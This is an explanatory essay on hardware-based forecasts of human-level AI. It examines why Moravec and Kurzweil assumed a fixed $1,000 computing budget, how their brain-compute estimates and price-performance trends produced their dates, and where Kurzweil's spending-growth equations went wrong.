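# Fixed-budget assumptions in hardware-based forecasts of human-level AI

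## What a hardware-based forecast calculates

Human-level AI means a computer system that can do the tasks a human brain can do. Since the 1970s, several researchers have tried to predict its arrival by treating the brain as a computer and asking when an artificial computer of the same power will be cheap enough to use. The best-known such forecasts came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. Both treated $1,000 as cheap enough.

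The method needs two estimates: how much computing a human-level system requires, and how much computing somebody could afford in each future year. The predicted date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Epoch AI, which researches trends in computing, divides a more recent forecast in much the same way. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, listed in more detail what a forecaster has to know: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone is likely to pay. The last of these depends on what people think a human-level machine would be worth, so a forecaster can't get it from brain scans or chip prices.

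### The calculation

Affordable computing is the product of two quantities:

affordable computing = budget × price-performance

The budget is the money available to spend on computing for one AI system. Price-performance is the amount of computing that one dollar buys. Forecasters often measure it as the number of operations (small steps, such as adding two numbers) that a dollar's worth of hardware performs each second.

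Suppose that doing a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, that a dollar buys 10⁹ operations per second, and that the budget is $1,000. A machine within that budget performs 10¹² operations per second, a thousandth of the requirement. Suppose also that price-performance doubles every two years. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a $1,000 machine meets the requirement after about 20 years.

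| Year | Operations per second per dollar | Budget | Affordable operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁹ | $1,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | $1,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 10¹² | $1,000 | 10¹⁵ |

Because the budget is fixed, all the growth in the right-hand column comes from price-performance. Once such a forecaster has chosen a budget and a figure for the brain, they only have to predict the price trend, and the date is very sensitive to it. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reported that price-performance had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years, but every 10 to 16 years in the latest data. The thousandfold gain in the example would take about 12 years at the faster rate and 30 to 48 years at the slower one.

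If the budget in the example also doubled every two years, the computing it could buy would double every year, and the machine would match the brain after 10 years instead of 20, even if chip prices fell no faster.

### Units, and the figure for the brain

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Later forecasters mostly count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

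In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. Grace converted this to roughly 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s using a rule of thumb from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who had compared the two measures across many real computers. The conversion is imprecise. Sandberg complained in 1998 that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the test program and chip design, and Moravec replied that the standard tests usually agree to within a factor of two. When computing prices halve every year or two, a twofold error moves the forecast date by only a year or two.

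Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain differ by far more than that. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Carlsmith explains the range in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. A typical cell fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal.

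Other researchers would include much finer biological detail, and their estimates are far higher. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* included estimates as high as 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so its price for the hardware for one brain in 2015 ranged from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. Even a correct FLOP/s figure would be incomplete, because a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough communication. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate.

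### Running a system and creating one

The $1,000 forecasts concern running compute, the operations per second needed to operate a finished AI system. In machine learning, developers create that system by running an unfinished version on many examples or practice attempts and adjusting it as they go. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. The total number of operations used in training is the training compute, and it is usually far larger than the compute needed to use the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

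In 1998, Moravec expected big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of anything that would fit in a robot, to do the learning. The manufacturer would then copy the results into cheap machines. His $1,000 figure was the price of a brain for one of those machines, not an estimate of what the factory would spend.

Training an AI system can take far more computation than running it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that an AI system able to transform the economy would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of work at human speed. Training it with 2020 methods would take between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, according to the group of estimates to which she gave the most weight. A single machine running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need about 30 million years to complete the smallest of those training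 runs.

The gap is just as wide in dollars. Carlsmith cites the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A hundred of them would cost $1 million and supply the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s needed to run Cotra's system. If one chip ran nonstop at full speed for three years, it would perform about 10²² FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its price. At that rate, 10³¹ FLOP would cost $10 trillion, excluding electricity.

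So a forecaster who wants to date the creation of an AI system has to measure price-performance as total operations per dollar and treat the budget as the money available for one training run. The same chips can perform more operations if they run for longer, so Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, multiplies spending, computing per dollar and the length of the training run.

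The sensible budget also changes. A buyer would compare the price of one machine with the value of the work it can do. A developer pays for training once and can then use or sell any number of copies, so a training run can be worth far more than $1,000 or a worker's salary. Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021) in an interview that the older forecasters had underestimated a cost they were not tracking, that of finding the right program once a computer exists that could run it.

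### Three dates that are easy to confuse

A claim that computers will match the brain by a certain year could mean that a rich project will be able to afford the hardware by then, that the hardware will cost less than a human worker, or that human-level AI will exist.

In a toy model by Moravec, the year in which hardware matches the brain depends on how much is spent on it. The model was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson (1998), who had asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* whether AI would progress faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everybody else lost their jobs. Moravec assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, that the brain needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. On these assumptions, the workstation reaches the brain's level in about year 20, when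 brain-equivalent hardware costs the same as a researcher. A supercomputer costing $10 million a year reaches it in year 14.

However, human-level AI would exist in year 14 only if the ten remaining researchers could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec doubted they could, because ten people could not do enough trial and error. Even if they succeeded, most customers would have to wait several years for the price to fall, since few jobs are worth $10 million a year.

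Comparing the machine with a worker requires assumptions about the worker's wage and the machine's lifetime. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) assumed a person who earns $100 an hour and hardware that lasts about three years, and concluded that the hardware could cost $2.6 million and still compete, a figure that holds only if the machine runs day and night. This is also a fixed budget, though 2,600 times as large as Moravec's and Kurzweil's. Using rough ranges for the brain's computing power, current hardware prices and the price trend, the calculation put the date of human-level hardware between 14 years before 2017 and 41 years after it.

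Grace calculated that if Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power was right, brain-equivalent computing cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Human-level AI did not appear in 2009, so either Moravec's figure was too low or the software was missing, and we can't tell which from the price of hardware. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI could also arrive before the hardware date, if its software used hardware more efficiently than the brain does and so needed a less powerful machine.

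All of these forecasts therefore also depend on software arriving, as the forecasters knew, but they disagreed about how long it would take. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, knowing when hardware will become cheap barely helps predict when AI will come. Moravec took nearly the opposite view. He accepted that other obstacles would appear if researchers suddenly received a huge amount of computing, but in his reply to Hanson he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. Grace thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, in which case human-level AI would still be unusually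 likely to arrive around the time brain-equivalent hardware does.

Kurzweil gave hardware and software separate dates. In Scientific American (2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and the software to arrive in 2029. He had already called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" in his 2005 book (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*), and he expected reverse-engineering the brain to supply the rest. A larger budget would have brought the hardware date forward, but it would have moved the software date only if brain researchers were waiting for computing they could not yet afford.

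## Moravec's forecasts and his choice of a $1,000 computer

In the 1970s, Moravec was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture. Moravec (1976) explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that he often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change to the program had helped, so a single test took hours. He couldn't reasonably try many of his ideas for improving the program because they would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower.

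Moravec concluded that computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match people at seeing, hearing and common sense. Over the next 25 years he estimated the gap several times and predicted when it would close. His best-known forecast, from 1998, was that a $1,000 computer would reach the power of a brain in the 2020s.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The 1998 estimate starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because computers could already do a similar job. Besides sensing light, the retina picks out edges and movement. It reports them to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibers, each of which covers one small patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions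 for each detection, so a computer that matches the retina has to run at

10 million detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes as much for its size, the whole brain is worth

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He thought that simulating a brain cell by cell would probably take more power. Shared among 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each one only 1,000 instructions per second, and a real neuron can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time.

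The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, doubted that such specialized and orderly tissue could represent the rest of the brain. He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but a smaller ratio means the figure was too large, and the requirement would drop to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also made an estimate by counting the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS, which is 10,000 times the lowest figure from the neuron comparison.

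Moravec defended extrapolating from the retina by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computing done in each cubic centimeter, regardless of the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might be atypical because it has to be thin and transparent, which could have forced evolution to pack it unusually well or prevented a better design. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

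Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue had 256 special chips and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so at chess Deep Blue matched a 3-million-MIPS computer, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. If so, the near tie between the two players is what one would expect from the retina calculation.

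The chess match is a weak check on Moravec's estimate, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec found the efficiency that made his two numbers agree and judged it reasonable. An efficiency of one in a thousand would have implied a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

### The chart and the date

To turn 100 million MIPS into a date, Moravec charted how many MIPS $1,000 of computer had provided since 1900. According to the caption in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), the chart covers 150 machines, starting with mechanical calculators. Few of them cost $1,000, but dividing each machine's speed by its price makes a room-sized mainframe comparable with a desktop computer. In the chart, $1,000 is therefore only a unit, and a curve of MIPS per million dollars would have the same shape. The $1,000 becomes a budget when Moravec reads off the year in which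 the curve reaches 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's curve bends upward on a logarithmic vertical scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate would appear as a straight line. The computing that a given sum could buy increased a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Computer capacity doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

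Moravec concluded that, at the present rate, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would have 100 million MIPS before 2030. We can roughly reproduce this forecast by starting from the personal computers of 1997, which Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put at a little over 100 MIPS. To reach 100 million MIPS, they needed to become a million times as powerful, which takes 20 doublings.

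| Doubling time | Year in which a 100-MIPS computer of 1997 becomes a 100-million-MIPS computer of the same price |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 2 years | 2037 |

The computers that AI researchers were using cost a few thousand dollars, so a $1,000 machine would be a year or two behind. Even so, with yearly doubling it would have reached the goal before 2020. Moravec's "2020s" therefore left some room for progress to slow, but not enough for it to return to the pace of the 1960s. He was more cautious about the robots themselves, which he expected to reach human-scale intelligence before 2050 (Moravec, 2003).

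Because Moravec fixed the budget, his forecast depended on prices, and he defended the price trend at length. He recalled that experienced engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were near their limit. The smallest details were about 3 micrometers across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and the chips would soon produce too much heat to remove. But research laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. By 1996 similar warnings were appearing about 0.1-micrometer details and billion-dollar factories. Moravec expected existing techniques to last another decade, after which components that exploit quantum effects would take over.

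Moravec gave the budget much less attention. He wrote that a humanlike machine would be worth building only once it cost less than a person, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for its "brain".

### How the budget shrank

Moravec had not always assumed a sum as small as $1,000. In 2004 he described four of his forecasts and said he had made a different assumption in each about who would pay.

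| When he made the forecast | Operations per second required | Budget | Predicted date of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories received | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | About 2030 |

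Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold over these years. It rose tenfold in the mid-1980s, when he reworked the calculation more carefully from what the retina does, and tenfold again in the 1990s, when he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. His assumed budget changed far more, falling by a factor of a few million.

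Moravec attributed the fall in his assumed budget to a series of disappointments. In 1974 he imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and using the machine as it grew to develop the programs. By the end of the decade he had concluded that there would be no Apollo project for AI, and by the mid-1980s even one supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. So he stopped considering what a determined government could build and instead plotted the falling price of computing until it reached a level that an ordinary laboratory or household might afford.

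Moravec later remembered a figure of a few billion dollars, but in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) he expected $1 million to be enough within ten years. He compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which executed about a million instructions a second. He concluded that a brain was worth about a million PDP-10s, first by counting the operations in human vision and then by counting how often 40 billion neurons could switch on and off. A bulk buyer could already put together a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10 for $1,000. A million of those would have cost $1 billion in 1976, which is closer to the sum he later remembered. He got from $1 billion to $1 million by predicting that computing would become 100 times cheaper in five years, as small processors went into stoves, cars and televisions, and another ten times cheaper in the five years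 after that.

Two years later, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) dropped the sudden price collapse and assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every five years. He also based his estimate on supercomputers this time, which offered less computing power per dollar than small machines. Matching the brain would take 10,000 of them at $10 million each. "At a hundred billion dollars, it's an offer easily refused", he wrote. Twenty years of falling prices would cut the cost to $10 million by the start of the 21st century. Special-purpose circuits might reduce it further, to "a year's salary", within the same twenty years.

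In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec gave dates for two budgets. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (A cluster at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million passed that speed in 2004.) So he knew that the budget affected the date. In his 1998 paper, he also wrote that the supercomputers of a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match a human mind, but he left them out of the forecast because he thought nobody would use them for that purpose.

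### The argument for a low price

In 1998, the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS. Moravec asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. He argued that scientists needed these machines for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could do, so AI would have to wait until computing power became cheaper.

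Moravec was right if the choice is between hiring a person and buying a supercomputer to do that person's job. But this argument doesn't justify choosing a $1,000 computer, because people cost far more than that, as Grace later objected. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec himself put the cost of a researcher at $100,000 a year, and in 1978 he had treated a year's salary as a low price for a human-equivalent machine.

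The figure makes more sense as the price of a part for a household robot. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec planned to start by selling navigation systems for factory vehicles and then robot vacuum cleaners at about $1,000, for which he saw a hundred million possible customers. Larger general-purpose robots would follow, with the computing power of a lizard (5,000 MIPS), then a mouse (100,000), a monkey (5 million) and finally a human (100 million). Sales of each generation would attract investment for the next. A constant budget is a reasonable assumption for this plan, because a company can't put a supercomputer in every household robot, and the amount a household will pay for an appliance doesn't grow a thousandfold in twenty years.

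However, it is a budget for each robot, and the developer also has to pay for the software, a cost it can spread over every copy. If a company spends $20 million developing a human-level program and sells 10,000 copies, development adds $2,000 to the cost of each. Moravec described this in the 1998 paper, writing that programs that understood speech had taken months or years to train, but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He didn't apply the point to his twenty-million-dollar machine.

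Copying the software does not make the hardware cheaper. If a human-level program needs a $20 million computer, then 10,000 working copies need $200 billion worth of computers, and very few people would want one at that price. Moravec's argument therefore supports a forecast of when human-level machines would become common. It gives much weaker support to a forecast of when the first one would exist, because a developer can build one at a loss and wait for hardware prices to fall. The wait could be short. In Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a human-level AI that cost a million dollars in 2020 would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade.

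Moravec expected large computers at the factory to do the robots' learning. Such a computer might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, or 100 billion MIPS if the robot has 100 million. When a robot's computer costs $1,000, the factory machine would cost about $1 million, assuming that large and small computers provide the same computing power per dollar. This is a modest sum for a manufacturer, but it is 1,000 times the budget in the forecast.

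Including the factory could make the forecast date earlier or later. The robots are of no use until the learning is finished, so if it took several years on a machine of that size, human-level robots would arrive later than their hardware. But with prices halving every year, the same $1 million would buy a single robot's brain ten years before $1,000 did. A manufacturer could then run and improve a human-level program in the factory long before consumers could afford a robot. Choosing between these dates requires an estimate of how much computing the learning takes, which Moravec didn't make.

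David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators alongside Hanson, disputed the $20 million argument. He thought the money would be well spent just to prove that a human-level machine was possible, since governments paid far more to test one theory of particle physics against another. He added that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 or $40 million might exceed it. Such a machine could help design better and cheaper successors, so its value would depend little on the wage of the person it replaced.

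Moravec answered that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because whoever buys such a computer also has to keep it supplied with work. Nobody outside a small circle thought AI was important enough to spend that much on. He said physicists had been in the same position before the Second World War, and governments became interested only when they saw the atomic bomb. Governments had paid for large AI-like projects in the 1960s, such as automatic translation, but the computers of the time were so inadequate that the money made no difference.

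He also argued that waiting was better than spending more, because computer power grew exponentially with time, whereas money bought "merely linear increases". A crash program might bring AI only a few years sooner. This is true of a single increase in spending, since doubling the budget once saves only one doubling time. But a budget that keeps doubling grows exponentially, just as price-performance does, and Moravec didn't consider that possibility in the forecast.

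In conversation, Moravec did expect companies to spend more, perhaps much more. He told Villa that if household robots took off, market forces would produce investment "dwarfing any government program". He told Hanson that Microsoft or another company might decide to give its researchers far more computing power, which would speed up the work somewhat. But he seems to have pictured the money being spread over a great many robots and engineers, rather than a company putting a large part of it into one computer.

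### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec had a historical reason not to count on larger budgets. Many of his colleagues thought that human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced programs with barely the abilities of an insect. He replied that for thirty of those years the programs had run on the same amount of computing. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, while the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

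Shrinking budgets were the cause. Moravec writes in *Power and Presence* that AI researchers used computers that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s, but in the paper of the same year he put the cost of the 1960s machines at a few million dollars. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS.

Moravec's doubling times give almost exactly this result. If price-performance doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that, it doubled about 14 times between 1965 and 1990, growing nearly 20,000-fold. The price of an AI researcher's computer fell 10,000-fold over the same period, so the power of such a computer hardly changed.

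AI funding fell for several reasons. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government supported AI in case it suddenly succeeded. But the early programs were disappointing, and military research funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. For most of the 1970s, AI laboratories used aging PDP-10s, and Stanford's laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS replacement only because the manufacturer donated it. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but more research groups shared it, and researchers liked having their own computers. All the gains in efficiency went into more and cheaper machines, which Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, called "dilution". Meanwhile, weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers.

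Many AI researchers also had little reason to campaign for a bigger machine, because they believed they already had enough computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from McCarthy's computer files at Stanford, doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, but said that present computers could do it with good enough programs.

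Hanson wasn't convinced that AI had progressed slowly because researchers spent decades using 1-MIPS computers. He argued that many of them had avoided areas such as chess, vision and speech, where results had improved with computer speed, because those areas obviously needed fast computers. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where more MIPS might not have helped. Moravec thought these researchers had made a giant mistake. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that imitating it takes both trillions of operations per second and an enormous amount of knowledge.

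Hanson also asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one any researcher could get. Moravec's history is mostly about the typical computer. Better ones existed, notably the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of small processors, and a handful of AI laboratories had one. Moravec had designed a network in 1976 to connect as many as a million processors, and he spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096. He tried half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors took too long to exchange data. His desktop computer provided 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done as well for far less money. By 1998 he had good practical reasons to think that a large sum spent on one machine would buy less useful computing than the price suggested.

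Pooling the money would also have caused political trouble. Moravec estimated that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories and giving it to the rest would have given those few 100 times the computing power, the same gain as about seven years of falling prices. The outcry would probably have cost the field 90% of its funding.

Chess was the main exception. A computer company whose machine won at chess got publicity worth millions of dollars, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs at one time or another. When a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open in 1977, it ran on a Control Data machine that executed 14 million instructions a second, while the computers in AI laboratories executed about one million. Some of this computing cost little, because the Control Data and Cray machines were new ones being tested before they went to the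 weapons laboratories. But the sponsors were also willing to pay for special hardware. Between the 1950s and 1997, chess programs went from hopeless play to beating the world champion, as the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Moravec mentioned oil exploration and intelligence gathering as other areas where high returns gave AI-like programs regular use of the largest computers.

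Around 1990, the price of an AI researcher's computer stopped its long fall. A researcher with a $1,000 personal computer didn't need a cheaper one, and once everybody had a machine, budgets no longer had to be spread over more of them. From then on, computing power rose as fast as price-performance, so the assumption of a constant budget fits the 1990s very well. Moravec's figures for AI and robotics programs are 1 MIPS in 1990, 30 in 1994, 500 in 1998 and 1,000 in 2000, which is ten doublings in ten years.

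Moravec still had little basis for assuming a fixed budget in a forecast that ran to the 2020s. By his own figures, the budget had changed 10,000-fold in the previous 25 years. The end of dilution explains why the budget stopped falling, but not why it would never rise. For that, Moravec relied on the lack of interest he saw among funders in the 1990s, and his history suggests that their interest depended on results. They had paid for large computers when AI looked promising and stopped when it disappointed. By 1998, as he wrote in the same paper, machines were reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country, and IBM had just built 256 special chips to win a chess match.

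## Kurzweil's $1,000 yardstick and his model of spending growth

Like Moravec, Kurzweil got his dates by extending a chart of how much computing $1,000 had bought. But Moravec saw little sign that anybody would pay for a large AI machine, whereas Kurzweil believed that spending on computing was growing exponentially and would continue to. His equations include a term for spending, but higher spending only makes computers improve faster, and the buyer's budget stays fixed at $1,000.

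### The brain estimate and the dates

Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column, estimated the brain's power by counting the connections between its nerve cells and multiplying by the speed at which each one works:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate, which he called "conservatively high", is 200 times Moravec's 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil counted 200 calculations a second for every connection, whether or not it was active, while Moravec assumed more efficient programs. Both estimates fall within Carlsmith's later range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

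In 1992 Kurzweil compared the human brain with the Ricoh RN100, a specialized computer that simulated 128 million connections per second, about 150 million times too slow to match the brain. He expected both the number of computing elements in such a machine and the speed of each element to double every 18 months, so that its power would quadruple. At that rate, power would grow a thousandfold every seven and a half years, and a personal computer would match the brain in 2012. If power had only doubled every 18 months, this would have taken until about 2033.

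*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) kept the brain figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ but gave a later date, around 2023, for when $1,000 would buy that much computing, although elsewhere the same essay said personal computers would reach it by around 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) halved the brain figure to 10¹⁶ and mentioned that some estimates were 100 times lower, as Moravec's is. In *Scientific American* in 2008, Kurzweil returned to 2 × 10¹⁶.

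| Year of the forecast | Calculations per second for one brain | When a personal or $1,000 computer would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2012 |
| 1999 (*The Age of Spiritual Machines*) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 |
| 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 in the text, about 2023 in the calculation |
| 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2020 in published questions and answers about the book, about 2023 in its appendix |
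| 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 |

Halving the brain figure made no visible difference because of the steepness of the curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Inside the exponent is another exponential, which multiplies by 3.4 every century. As a result, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Putting some years into the formula gives the following:

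| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The curve passes 10¹⁶ around the start of 2023 and 2 × 10¹⁶ less than a year later. In the 2005 book Kurzweil also considered a more detailed simulation that would reproduce the irregular behavior of every neuron and connection, which would need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. That thousandfold increase moves the date only to 2031 or 2032. Kurzweil pointed out this insensitivity and regarded it as a strength of the method. Anyone who doubted his figure for the brain could change it by a few powers of ten and still get a date in the first half of the century.

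Kurzweil's forecast requires the price trend to hold, and he wrote that his figures from 2000 onward also assumed chips designed for neural-net calculations, the simple sums needed to imitate connections between neurons. He thought these chips would do the calculations at least 100 times more cheaply than a conventional processor such as a Pentium, and that the saving was worth about six years. By his reckoning, a buyer who had to use conventional processors would wait until almost 2030.

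Kurzweil gave more argument for measuring price-performance than for choosing $1,000. He preferred speed per unit of cost to the size of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, because engineers also make computers faster in other ways, such as by starting one instruction before the last has finished. This is a good reason to plot price-performance, but it doesn't support any particular sum. Unlike Moravec, he doesn't seem to have regarded $1,000 as a threshold below which human-level AI becomes worth building, and he gave dates for other sums too. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. He expected supercomputers, which cost far more than $1,000, to reach that level, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. He expected Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was already building, to provide a twentieth of that by 2005.

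### Where spending enters the equations

What Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns is the idea that each generation of a technology helps people to build the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so better computers should lead to faster improvement. To express this, he used two quantities. V is price-performance, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

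V = C₁ · W

W = C₂ · ∫ V dt

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives dW/dt = C₁ · C₂ · W. Knowledge and price-performance therefore both grow at an ordinary exponential rate, with a fixed doubling time.

But Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time falling from about three years early in the century to about one year at the end. To explain this, he added N, the amount spent on computing. He had a reason to expect it to grow: as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into developing it further. The second equation becomes

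W = C₂ · ∫ N · V dt,

so knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people are paying for, the number of dollars multiplied by what each dollar buys. Kurzweil let N grow exponentially and concluded that V would follow a double exponential, in which the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

He was right about the conclusion, but the formula he printed in 2001 is something else. It reads

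V = Cₐ · (C_b^(C_c · t))^(C_d · t),

and since raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, this is the same as Cₐ · C_b^(C_c · C_d · t²). The exponent grows only as the square of time. If we solve the equation ourselves, we start from

dW/dt = C₁ · C₂ · N · W,

which means that the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is C₁ · C₂ · N. With N = N₀ · e^(gt), where g is the growth rate of spending, the solution is

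W = W₀ · exp[(C₁ · C₂ · N₀ / g) · (e^(gt) − 1)].

Because V is proportional to W, it has the same shape, and this one is a true double exponential.

The two formulas soon give different results. Suppose that spending doubles every ten years and that price-performance is doubling every four years at the end of the first decade. In the correct solution, price-performance is doubling every two years at the end of the second decade and every year at the end of the third. In the printed formula, the growth rate rises by the same amount each decade, so the doubling time falls from four years to two years and then to 16 months.

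Kurzweil corrected this error in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote the model as differential equations and gave a double-exponential solution. The error had not affected his dates, because they came from the curve he had fitted to real computers, which was already a double exponential.

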